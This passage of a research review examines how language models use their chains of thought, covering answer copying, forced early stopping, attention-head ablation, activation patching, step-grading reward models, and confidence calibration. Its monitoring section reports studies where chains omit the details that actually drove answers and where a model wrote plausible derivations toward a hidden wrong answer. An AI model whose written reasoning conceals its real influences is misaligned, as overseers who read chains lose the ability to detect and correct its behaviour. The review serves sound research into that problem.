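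In forced-answer mode, the receivers probably copied the answer in many cases. The four receivers' accuracy curves were almost identical, which suggests that success depended on what the text contained. But the 94.5% doesn't establish how often they copied, because a tenth of a long AIME chain can hold many calculations. A receiver that first succeeds in the tenth where the answer appears might have been able to finish the problem a few lines earlier. Cutting the chain just before and just after the answer token would help distinguish copying the answer from working it out.

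Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the chain stated the answer. On ZebraLogic, where the answer to each puzzle is a whole table of assignments, the figure was 40.1%. But when receivers first solved a ZebraLogic puzzle in forced-answer mode, they had already seen an average of 82.8% of the table's entries. Marking only the point where the complete answer appears can therefore miss how much of it the model has already read.

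### Chains written toward a known answer

A stopping test should give very different results if the model knows the answer before it starts. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for each of 935 math problems, one from the question alone and the other after seeing the correct answer and an instruction to reason toward it. They kept only problems for which both chains ended with the correct answer.

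When the model had seen the answer, the answer appeared in the first fifth of its reasoning 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% when it hadn't. The first mention typically came 30% of the way through the chain, rather than 59%. Stopping these chains early would often produce a correct answer before the model had done any working.

Chains written toward a known answer don't always reveal it this early. In Shen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, having the answer key hardly changed how soon an explanation revealed the answer. The different instructions may be part of the reason.

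Lee and colleagues then trained the same model on each set of chains. The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500.

| How the model wrote the training chains | MATH-500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 95.1 |
| Seeing the answer, told to reason toward it | 78.9 |
| Seeing the answer, told to derive it first | 90.7 |

Training on chains written toward the answer lowered the score by 16.2 points, even though every chain was correct. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the gap was 27.2 points. These chains were shorter than the others, but length doesn't explain the loss, because the model still scored 95.0% when trained on the other chains shortened to match. With two instructions that were more neutral, the model trained on chains written with the answer visible scored 93.7% and 94.3%, so having the answer visible wasn't the main problem either.

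Stating the answer early seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only the 438 answer-visible chains that stated the answer in the first fifth, and it scored 64.2%. They then deleted the one line in each chain where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text, and accuracy rose to 88.8%. A model trained on answer-blind chains for the same problems scored 94.0%.

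The trained model also stated answers early when it was not shown them, so it had apparently learned to give an answer before working one out. It stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of 48.7% of its own MATH-500 chains, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on answer-blind chains. When its answer was wrong, the rate was 74.2%.

This is strong evidence that a correct chain can be a poor record of how to find an answer. It doesn't show how often models write such chains in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues supplied the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

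### When a forced stop doesn't stop the reasoning

To stop a reasoning model early, researchers usually insert the marker that closes the thinking span and let the model write its answer. This test assumes that the model stops reasoning at the marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models keep reasoning in the answer and later write the closing marker a second time. They call this spurious termination.

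The tests covered four reasoning models on five benchmarks and used two methods to choose where to stop. One stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and the other stops when successive trial answers agree. The table shows how often the model wrote a second marker, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Stop when confident (%) | Stop when answers agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
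| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

None of the models did this when they ended their own thinking. In the affected AIME runs of R1-Distill-14B with the first stopping method, the extra reasoning before the second marker was typically about 4,700 tokens long and contained "Wait" 22 times.

The earliest stops are the most vulnerable. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate rose to about 40% when the stop removed more than 90% of the reasoning. This can distort the most important part of a stopping curve, making an answer look available early when the model worked it out after the stop.

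Koh and colleagues estimated the effect by increasing R1-Distill-14B's attention to the inserted marker, which prevented most of the extra reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 affected MATH-500 problems and rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on the other 401. The total number of correct answers went from 437 to 438, so the average score alone would not have shown the drop on the affected problems.

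Forbidding a second marker made the model write even longer answers and score lower. Adding a phrase before the marker saying that the answer comes next worked much better, cutting the rate from 16.3% to 0.1%. But answers still averaged 444 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a calculation, so the reply also needs a tight length limit.

Continued reasoning probably affected the forced answers in *Reasoning that Travels* less, because the researchers closed the thinking span and then added "the final answer is". Receivers' accuracy on AIME also stayed low until late in the chain. It would have risen earlier if they had often continued reasoning. Garcia's models don't use a separate thinking span, but they seem to have answered at once, since they scored 1.5% with no steps.

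### Lucky guesses, coincidences and rejected answers

Even when the model stops properly, it may give an early correct answer without relying on the chain, because it saw the problem in training or can guess. This is a particular concern for MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice and often tests subjects covered in the model's training. Scores on MMLU-Pro differed between receivers before the receivers were given any of the chain, and the ranking stayed roughly the same through much of it.

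Accuracy with no steps gives a baseline for these successes, but it doesn't separate recall from a quick calculation the model doesn't write out. Changing the numbers in the problem can help distinguish them. If each box holds 14 pencils, the answer becomes 33. A model that still answers 27 after reading only the question is probably recalling the original problem, while one that answers 33 has probably done the calculation.

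A lucky guess may also disappear at the next stop. *Reasoning that Travels* tested ending AIME chains as soon as all four receivers gave the same forced answer. Only 66.9% of these agreements came after the correct answer had appeared, and accuracy was 11.9 points below that of the models that wrote the chains. When the rule required the same agreed answer at two stops in a row, 91.7% of agreements came after the correct answer had appeared, and accuracy was 1.5 points above the writers'. Stopping tests should therefore record both when a correct answer first occurs and whether it lasts.

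The first answer token can also be misleading, because the same number may appear earlier for another reason. The rule for AIME in *Reasoning that Travels* doesn't exclude such coincidences, so it can mark the answer as revealed too early. The share of forced successes that came before the answer was actually available may therefore be higher than 5.5%.

Coincidences may also explain some of the early answers that Lee and colleagues counted. In more than a quarter of the chains written without access to the answer, it still appeared in the first fifth. When the answer appeared early in a problem's answer-visible chain, it also appeared early in the answer-blind chain 48.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the other problems. Some answers are evidently more likely to appear early, perhaps because they are small numbers or easy to guess.

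A model can also write the right answer and then reject it. In the pencil problem, it might reach 27, consider whether the 36 already excludes the broken pencils, switch to 36, and return to 27 after rereading the question. The model hasn't settled on 27 when it first writes it. Stopping the chain after every step would show the trial answer change from 27 to 36 and back, but searching the text for the first 27 would miss these changes.

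### Early answers in long chains

Kang and colleagues and *Stop When Reasoning Converges* showed that reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they stop writing. But those measurements can only be made after the model finishes, because they compare trial answers with the final answer.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* tests several stopping rules, and the results show how much this matters. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on five math and science benchmarks.

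| When the model stops | Accuracy (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 81.7 | 0 |
| When successive trial answers agree | 23.2 | 90.9 |
| When a trial answer is confident enough | 81.3 | 22.4 |
| When steps repeat earlier ones, and trial answers are confident and agree | 82.5 | 28.2 |

When the model was stopped as soon as its trial answers agreed, it solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 or 2025, although it solved 83.3% of each set when it could finish. Agreement is weak evidence that the model has reached its answer, because it can make the same wrong guess twice. In the pencil problem, it might reply 36 at two stops in a row because it hasn't subtracted the broken pencils yet.

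The last rule in the table, which the researchers call PUMA, waits until the reasoning becomes repetitive before it checks the trial answers, and has a fallback for chains that get stuck in a loop. Across five models, it saved an average of 26.2% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy, so much of the model's later checking makes no difference to whether it gets the problem right. The saving is well below the 41–52% of reasoning that comes after the model first reaches the answer, because a correct answer doesn't look final when the model first writes it.

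## Tracing the answer inside the model

Editing a model's reasoning text can show which parts of the text affect the final answer, but not how the model uses them. For example, when a small model copies a planted number, the edit doesn't show which parts of the network carry the number to the answer. Researchers can look for those parts in models whose weights they can download.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, and each head gives every earlier token a weight.

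Researchers use these parts in three main ways:

- Ablation switches a component off and measures what gets worse. It can show whether particular heads carry the answer while the text stays the same.
- Activation patching moves internal values from one run into another, as Kudo and colleagues did with their equation puzzles. It can show whether a hidden state contains something useful that the text doesn't.
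- Attention weights show where the model looks as it writes each answer token. Reading them changes nothing in the model.

### Switching off attention heads

To find the attention heads that copy the answer, Liu ranked each model's heads by how much attention they gave the correct answer in the reasoning text just before the model had to repeat it. Liu then set the output of the top five heads to zero and tested each model on other problems.

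| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 99.0 | 100 | 69.7 |
| Top five heads off | 79.0 | 100 | 64.8 |
| Five random heads off | 99.0 | 100 | 70.9 |

Turning off five of Llama's 512 heads lowered its accuracy by 20 points, a striking drop for so few heads, and a comparison with 1,000 random sets gave p < 0.001. But these heads can't be the only route from the text to the answer, because Llama still got 79% right without them, compared with about 18% when Liu cut the chain before the answer appeared. Other heads were presumably still passing the answer along.

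Llama made 21 errors with the five heads turned off. None was a verbatim copy, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer, like answering 54 or 81 to the pencil problem. Liu interprets this as a shift from copying to recalculating. That's possible, but it's unclear why recalculating 36 − 9 would give 54. A damaged copying process might produce the same errors, and Liu didn't trace where the multiples came from.

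Qwen seems to spread the job over many more heads. Its accuracy was still 93.5% with ten of its 336 heads turned off, then fell to 85.5% with 14, 67.5% with 15 and 22.0% with 20. As a control, Liu turned off random heads only in sets of five, so some of this drop may be general damage to the model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 arithmetic word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. Patching single heads had little effect, but patching sets of heads made the no-chain run behave more like the run with a chain. Patches from a different problem also helped somewhat, though they couldn't have supplied the answer, which shows how much that control matters.

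Dura and colleagues then switched off a set of heads chosen this way, and accuracy with a chain fell from 65.6% to 0%. Switching off randomly chosen heads lowered it to 37.5%, which suggests that much of the loss didn't depend on which heads were chosen. Switching off the chosen heads also lowered accuracy on plain sums such as 14 + 312, from 34.4% to 9.4%, so these heads evidently do more than read chains. They were also off while the model wrote its chain, so the experiment doesn't isolate how the model reads the answer from the chain.

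Setting a head's output to zero is also a drastic change, because later layers may never have received such an input. A gentler method replaces the output with its average over other problems, which removes what is specific to the current problem and keeps the rest. Setting one head in Gemma's layer 14 to zero lowered Gemma's score by 19.4 points, but when Liu used the head's average instead, the score fell by only 0.5. That head probably supplies something Gemma needs on every problem rather than the answer to the current one. Replacing the outputs of 20 heads with their averages at the same time still lowered the score by 52 points, so as a group they seem to carry information specific to the problem.

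Llama's results also depend on the method. With averaging, Llama lost at most 6.5 points, while Qwen lost 33.5 with 20 heads averaged. Liu says the overall results of the two methods converge, and both do produce losses in all three models. But Llama shows the smallest effect with averaging, even though it shows the clearest effect from five heads with the other method. The case for a small group of copying heads in Llama is therefore weaker than the 20-point loss suggests.

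Liu also patched Qwen, moving the outputs of 20 heads from a run with an ordered chain into a run with a shuffled one. This raised accuracy from 69.3% to 88.0%, recovering 61% of the loss from shuffling. However, much of that loss seems to come from Qwen continuing a numbered list instead of answering, so some of these heads may restore the format rather than carry the answer.

### Moving hidden states into a run with no chain

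If the hidden states of a chain contain the solution, copying one into a run with no chain should help the model answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. They had the model solve each problem step by step, then started a second run with an instruction to give only the final number. In the second run, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from the chain and let the model generate up to 400 more tokens. They repeated this for every token in the chain, at about half the layers.

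| GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a chain | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy with no chain | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Problems where at least one patch gave the right answer | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because a problem counts as solved if any one patch succeeds, and a chain of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches to try. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the successful patches for 100 problems and replaced the hidden states with random values of the same overall size. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. These problems had about 650 successful patches each on average, so random values would probably have solved many of them at least once. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report the share of problems that random values solve at least once, which would be the fair comparison for the 99.5%.

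After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution. When it gave only a short final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly better than the 8.7% it scored with no patch. Many of the successful patches therefore seem to have made the model start writing out the steps that the prompt had forbidden, which a hidden state could do without containing any of the solution.

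The type of token mattered as well. The table shows how often patches from each type gave the right answer.

| Token in the chain | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, such as "eats" | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Person or thing, such as "ducks" | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Result of a calculation | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Number going into a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |

Surprisingly, patches from verbs carried more of the solution than patches from the results of calculations. This may be partly because patches from verbs more often led to written working, while patches from number tokens usually led to a short answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because verbs also did better when both kinds of patch led to a full solution. A verb's hidden state may contain more about the situation in the problem.

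Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time in Llama, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, patching a single position and layer in the first quarter solved 80% of the problems, while no position in the other quarters solved more than 24%. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that information for solving the task is concentrated early in the chain. Alternatively, these early states may only switch the model to working step by step, which normally gives it 84.6% accuracy.

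When Llama had fewer than 25 tokens to respond, it solved the most problems with patches from the last quarter, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. Late hidden states seem to contain something close to the answer.

Useful information can therefore be present before the model has written any answer. This is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' finding that their probes couldn't read the final answer until the model was writing it, because a state may help a model begin solving the pencil problem without containing 27.

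Patching also worked when the original chain was wrong. Llama got 211 problems wrong, and at least one patch produced the right answer for 205 of them. Successful patches were much rarer than in correct chains, averaging about 13% of those tried per problem. In one example, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question asks how many more hours it needs to fly another 2,000 miles. The chain reached the correct answer, 5, but then subtracted the first 3 hours and answered 2. When Mehrafarin and colleagues patched in the hidden state from the word "Rate", the model worked the problem out again and stopped at 5. This doesn't show that the model was holding the right answer internally while it wrote 2.

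### Where the answer tokens look

Reasoning models usually write a short solution after their thinking span, so researchers can see which part of the thinking each word of the answer attends to. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MATH-500 problems, the answer tokens gave substantial attention to the thinking, more than to the question but less than to each other.

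As the model wrote its answer, the attention of some heads in the middle layers moved forward through the reasoning text from its beginning. It often stopped near words such as "wait", where the model had started to check its work. Zhang and colleagues call these heads "reasoning-focus heads" and found that they overlapped little with heads already known for copying or retrieving text.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured this movement by finding the centre of each answer token's attention:

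centre = sum of (position in the thinking × attention weight)

Positions run from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In correct GSM8K solutions, the centre moved steadily forward, while the model also kept returning to important steps and conclusions. Annotators found this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones. (They disagreed on three others.)

A focus that moves through the whole chain and copying from the end could easily both occur, because the models had different tasks. Liu's models had to give a single number, while these models wrote out a solution. For the pencil problem, the solution might be "Three boxes hold 36 pencils. Nine are broken, so 27 are left." The model could attend to the middle of the thinking as it writes 36 and to the end as it writes 27.

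The model could also copy 27 from working it has just written in the answer. To compare the accounts directly, researchers would have to look only at attention from the point where the model produces the final number. The centre of attention can also mislead. If attention is split evenly between the beginning and end of the thinking, its centre is in the middle, which may receive no attention.

A long chain full of false starts may cause both a wrong answer and disorderly attention, so the link with correctness doesn't show that orderly reading causes correct answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to encourage orderly reading by adding a direction to the model's hidden states, which raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 2.6 points. In the model with that largest gain, a similar method that didn't select examples by reading pattern gained 1.7 points. The direction also came from comparing correct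 solutions with incorrect ones, so even the remaining gain may not come from how the model reads.

A more basic limitation is that attention weights show how much a head takes from each token, but not what it takes or whether later layers use it. A span's total attention can also be high because the span is long. One head in the first layer of Zhang and colleagues' Llama model spread its attention almost evenly, so the long thinking span received a large share, with no evidence that the head was responding to the reasoning.

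In another case, a model had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24 but left out the −24 because it had written "C is 0" in its thinking. A reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0, which probably explains the mistake, although the same head also attended to the −24.

Liu's results support the same conclusion. Only 6 of the 20 Qwen heads that best reversed the effect of shuffling were among the 20 that attended most to the answer. The Gemma head that lowered the score by 19.4 points when set to zero wasn't among that model's top five for attention to the answer either.

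Zhang and colleagues therefore added a patching test, using pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They copied the model's hidden state at the answer stated at the end of one question's chain into the run for the other question. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other answer, the effect reached about 0.5. That may only make the two answers about equally likely, but it shows that the answer stated in the chain influences the final one.

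The effect was stronger when the answer in the chain used the same \boxed{} format as the final answer. This fits the copying account well, though the questions weren't multi-step math problems.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Editing a model's chain may change how the model uses it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested this possibility by having GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed the 511 in the second sum to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across 256 chains, the model followed such changes only 21.1% of the time.

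The low rate apparently understates how important this step normally is, because the edit changed the model's attention. Making the attention heads use weights saved from unedited chains raised the rate to 73.3%. Weights saved from other edited chains gave 14.7%, so substituting saved weights didn't raise the rate by itself.

Kang, Musker and colleagues also patched in the changed number at different layers. The model mostly followed the changed number when the patch was at layers 5 to 19, but usually kept its original answer when the patch was earlier or later. The researchers suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and later layers then use other information.

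Repetition in the chain helps explain where that other information comes from. The number 511 appears once as a result and again at the start of the next sum. The final sum appears three times before the model replies, first as the result of the last addition and then in two more statements.

| What changes in the chain | Model follows the change (%) |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4 |
| Second 511 only | 21.1 |
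| Both | 100 |
| Second statement repeating the final sum only | 0 |
| Both statements repeating the final sum | 99.2 |

GPT-OSS-20B can copy a wrong answer into its reply, but in these chains it did so only when the two statements agreed. This could help explain why the larger GPT-OSS ignored the planted 123 in its AIME chains, which still contained the correct answer. It also means researchers who edit only one copy of a number can badly underestimate how much a model depends on it.

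The 73.3% doesn't cleanly measure normal behaviour either, because fixing the attention is itself an intervention. When Kang, Musker and colleagues edited the result of the last addition, the model repeated the changed number in the next statement less often with either set of saved attention weights than when it computed its own. They suggest that the procedure damages some of the model's mechanisms. The task is also so easy that GPT-OSS may be able to get the sum without the chain, which would give it another way to recover from an edit. This is harder on AIME problems, which even the larger GPT-OSS rarely gets right without a chain.

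The objection most weakens the evidence from experiments that found little effect from corrupting the steps. In Liu's tests, correcting the steps did not help the small Qwen when the right answer was visible. But Qwen might use the steps in an intact chain and rely on the stated answer only when the steps stop making sense. The same problem applies to the small losses Garcia found from corrupting steps.

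The evidence that small models copy planted answers is stronger. If a model tends to ignore edited text, a planted answer should influence it less, yet the Qwen and Llama models Liu tested followed the planted answer about nine times in ten. They did so even when the earlier steps were correct and every copy of the answer had the same wrong value, so errors in those steps can't have caused the copying.

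Kudo and colleagues' probe results also aren't affected by this problem, because reading a hidden state doesn't alter it. Neither are the attention patterns, though they can't establish cause.

Liu's head ablations are harder to judge. The 20-point loss for Llama may understate the main heads' effect, because other heads may compensate when those are disabled, but setting outputs to zero may also overstate it. Mehrafarin and colleagues' results are the most open to question, because their patches often made the model write out reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. The results show what a hidden state can cause in a new run, but not what it did in the original one.

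## What the results mean for grading, monitoring and trusting chains

Copying the final answer from the chain matters more for some uses of the chain than for others. Some developers score the steps to train a model or to choose between several solutions. Others read chains for signs of misbehaviour. A system may also use the model's certainty to decide whether to trust an answer, and copying directly distorts that certainty.

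### Grading the steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, where an ordinary grader scores only the final answer. Researchers use the name for two different kinds of score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the score is the probability that a step is correct, and the training data mark the first error in each solution. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score after step t is the chance that the solution will end well:

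q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

A model learns this second score from samples of how solutions continue after each step.

The two scores can differ. In the pencil problem, a model might mistakenly multiply the number of boxes by the number of broken pencils, write "3 × 9 = 27", and reach the right answer by accident. A good judge of correctness should reject that step, but q_t should be close to 1 because the model will almost certainly answer 27.

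Developers often combine step scores to rank whole solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores for some process reward models and takes the lowest score for others. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.16 by the first method and 0.2 by the second, so one low step score can give a whole solution a low score under either method.

Liu argues that step scoring relies on a link between the quality of the steps and how the model computes the answer. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, correcting the steps hardly changed the answer when the right number was already visible. Liu concludes that step scores are only weakly tied to the answer in models this small, and recommends checking the final answer instead. Garcia suspects that a process reward model may reward a step for agreeing with the stated answer, whether or not the step helped produce it.

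Neither of them tested a process reward model, and their argument doesn't undermine step grading in general. A grader can mark "36 − 9 = 19" wrong without knowing whether the model later copies the 19 or ignores it. Step quality also affects the final answer while the model is writing. If the model writes 19 in its last step and then copies it, the error carries into the final answer, so reliable copying can make a bad step more damaging.

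Garcia also says that process reward models depend on corruption studies to assign credit to steps. Neither kind of training described above requires corrupting a finished chain, so a flaw in those studies doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward models.

The concern is more convincing for scores that predict success, as the example "3 × 9 = 27" shows. Garcia recommends testing process reward models on chains with and without answer lines. If adding "The answer is 27" to a bad derivation raised its score, the scorer would be responding to the answer.

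The evidence also comes mainly from small open models. Liu notes that well-known work on process reward models used far larger ones. Garcia's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, almost never followed a planted answer.

A correct step may also not have mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important steps look with how much they affect the outcome. The text indicated reasonably well which steps mattered in incorrect responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. A high correctness score therefore shouldn't be used as a measure of importance.

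### Monitoring: was the chain needed?

Monitoring means reading a model's chain, usually with a second model, to predict or explain the first model's behaviour. The chain may be a poor guide if the model could have given the same answer without it. For example, the pencil chain contains 27, but the model may not have needed to write it. To find out, a researcher has to make the model answer without the chain.

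If a model copies its final answer, say 27, from its own working, a monitor can still read the working that led to 27.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what chains reveal with what models can already answer. They predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial chains in three ways: training a probe on the model's internal states, forcing the model to answer, and asking another model whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

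On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap was also smaller on the harder questions, but it only fell from 0.435 to 0.227.

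Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", but the measurements would fit equally well if the model has a likely answer early and spends the rest of the chain checking it. Some delay in the monitor's predictions was also inevitable, because the researchers told it not to predict an answer until the text supported one.

Even when a model needs its reasoning chain to reach the right answer, much of the chain can be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often settles on its answer in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. On the harder benchmarks in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), about 32–67% of the reasoning tokens come after the predicted answer last changes. The text before that point is therefore more useful for finding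 out why a model chose its answer.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow a chain (legibility) and whether it contained all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output (coverage). They used only hard benchmarks, including AIME, because a chain for an easy problem may be a rationalisation. Another language model scored only the chains that led to correct answers. Across five models, legibility averaged 97.3–99.9% of the maximum and coverage 95.3–99.4%.

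These scores describe the text, and Emmons and colleagues treat whether the chain reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question. A model could copy its final answer from a chain with perfect coverage. They also inferred from the difficulty of the benchmarks that the chains were necessary, but did not test each problem without a chain.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, did run that test. They counted a chain as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' details, with ten conditions to choose from. To measure the influence of a single detail, they removed it from the prompt and compared how often the model was right with it (p₁) and without it (p₀):

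minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Sex must then have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers to prompts that included it. If the reasoning chains included the main influences on those answers, at least a fifth of them would mention sex as a reason.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either one as a reason.

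The model might have needed the chain for something else, such as interpreting laboratory values, and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues kept chains written without the detail and added it to the prompt only when the model had settled on an answer. For one of the conditions, adding it this late produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Both details therefore affected the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote, although the text didn't present them as reasons.

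This is compatible with high coverage, because a chain can contain every step to the diagnosis without showing why the model took those steps. Similarly, Shen and colleagues' tutoring model wrote ordinary-looking derivations that ended with the wrong number from a private answer key.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model has to devote many consecutive tokens mainly to what the monitor is looking for, but they haven't tested this. Their tasks were harmless, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. Their measure can't catch a model that lists every detail as a reason, including details that had no influence.

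Developers can try to make the answer depend more on the chain. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to give whatever answer a supplied chain reaches, even a wrong one, and stop it from attending directly to the question while it writes the answer. They report an average relative improvement of 37% in faithfulness over the strongest alternatives. But their main measures involve cutting the chain short or replacing it with dots. Both changes also remove the answer, so a model that only copied the answer line would score well on both measures.

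### Why certainty becomes a worse guide

A system can refuse to answer when a model is unsure, but this helps only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. A common measure of certainty is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. *The Cost of Reasoning*, the March 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, tests how well this probability ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than random. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista (visual math problems) and OK-VQA (general-knowledge questions about pictures).

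| Reasoning before the answer | MathVista | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| Intact | 0.115 | 0.141 |
| Answer masked | 0.200 | 0.475 |
| Same number of random tokens masked | −0.032 | 0.210 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on these MathVista problems from 62.9% to 72.9%, but the model's certainty became much less useful. The researchers masked each answer the model had given, right or wrong, and then measured the probability of that same answer. Masking could therefore change how the answers ranked by probability, but not the model's accuracy.

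Masking the answer recovered about a fifth of the loss on MathVista, while masking random tokens made the ranking worse. On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered nearly all of the loss, although random masking helped a little too. The smaller recovery in mathematics makes sense, because a line such as "36 − 9 = [MASK]" still makes 27 easy to predict. Masking other numbers would be a stricter control than masking random tokens, most of which are probably words.

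Certainty rises because a token's probability depends on everything before it. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the pencil problem and writes "36 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25." It may then give 25 a probability of 0.99 as its final answer. That is a good estimate of how likely 25 is to come next, but it gives almost no information about whether 25 is correct.

The model's doubt hasn't disappeared. It shows up in which chain the model writes:

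P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

The sum runs over all the chains the model might write. If 70% of chains end with 27 and 30% end with 25, a model that always copies gives 27 an overall probability of 0.7. But within any one chain, the last factor is close to 1, even when the chain is wrong. Measuring the model's certainty at the final answer captures only that factor.

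Qwen3-VL-8B showed an extreme version of this when it had to reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, on 200 MathVista problems. After the first round, with its earlier answer still in the context, the model gave its next answer a probability close to 1. In ordinary runs, certainty rose at nearly the same rate whether or not the chain ended correctly.

Comparing the answers from several chains recovers some of the lost information about the model's uncertainty. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and measured certainty as the share that matched the most common answer. On MathVista, the ranking score for this measure rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it, but on a task of identifying pet breeds it fell from 0.525 to 0.264. Sampling ten chains also takes more compute than sampling one, and a model that misreads a problem the same way every time will get a high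 certainty score for a wrong answer.

### A report for one model

An evaluator describing how a model uses its chains should publish six figures together. Garcia's experiments supply five of them for Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K. For each figure, the table gives one claim that it supports and one that it doesn't.

| Test | Result | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 97% right | "Given a full correct solution, the model can state the answer." | "The model can solve 97% of these problems." |
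| Question only | 6% right | "The model needs something in the chain for most of these problems." | "The model needs the steps." |
| Every answer masked | Not measured | Nothing | "The model can finish a solution when the answer is missing." |
| Answer line stripped | 96% right on 300 problems, 58% on another 200 | "The model can often answer without a closing answer line." | "The model works the answer out from the steps." |
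| Wrong answer line | 63% followed it, 28% right | "A wrong closing line often overrides a correct result in the steps." | "The model doesn't reason." |
| Early stop, own chains | 1.5% right with no steps, 2% after one, 56% with the complete chain | "The model can rarely give the answer before it has written several steps." | "The chain shows everything that influenced the answer." |

Together, the figures indicate that Qwen 2.5-3B needs a chain to reach most of its answers, and that it often follows the closing line of a finished solution when the steps conflict with it. They don't support Garcia's description of the steps as "justificatory decoration" at readout, because correct steps made the model much more likely to depart from a wrong closing line.

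These figures come from different sets of problems, and only the early stops use the model's own chains, so subtracting one row from another could be misleading. A proper report would use the same problems and chains throughout. It would also state whether the model could keep reasoning, which sentence replaced the answer line, and how many times the correct answer still appeared in each edited chain.

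The most important figure, Qwen 2.5-3B's score with every answer masked, is missing. If it were about 6%, and masking other numbers lowered the score much less, an evaluator could say that nearly all of the chain's benefit at readout depended on the visible answer. If it were 90%, the evaluator could say that the model can usually recover a missing answer, but not that it follows the whole solution.
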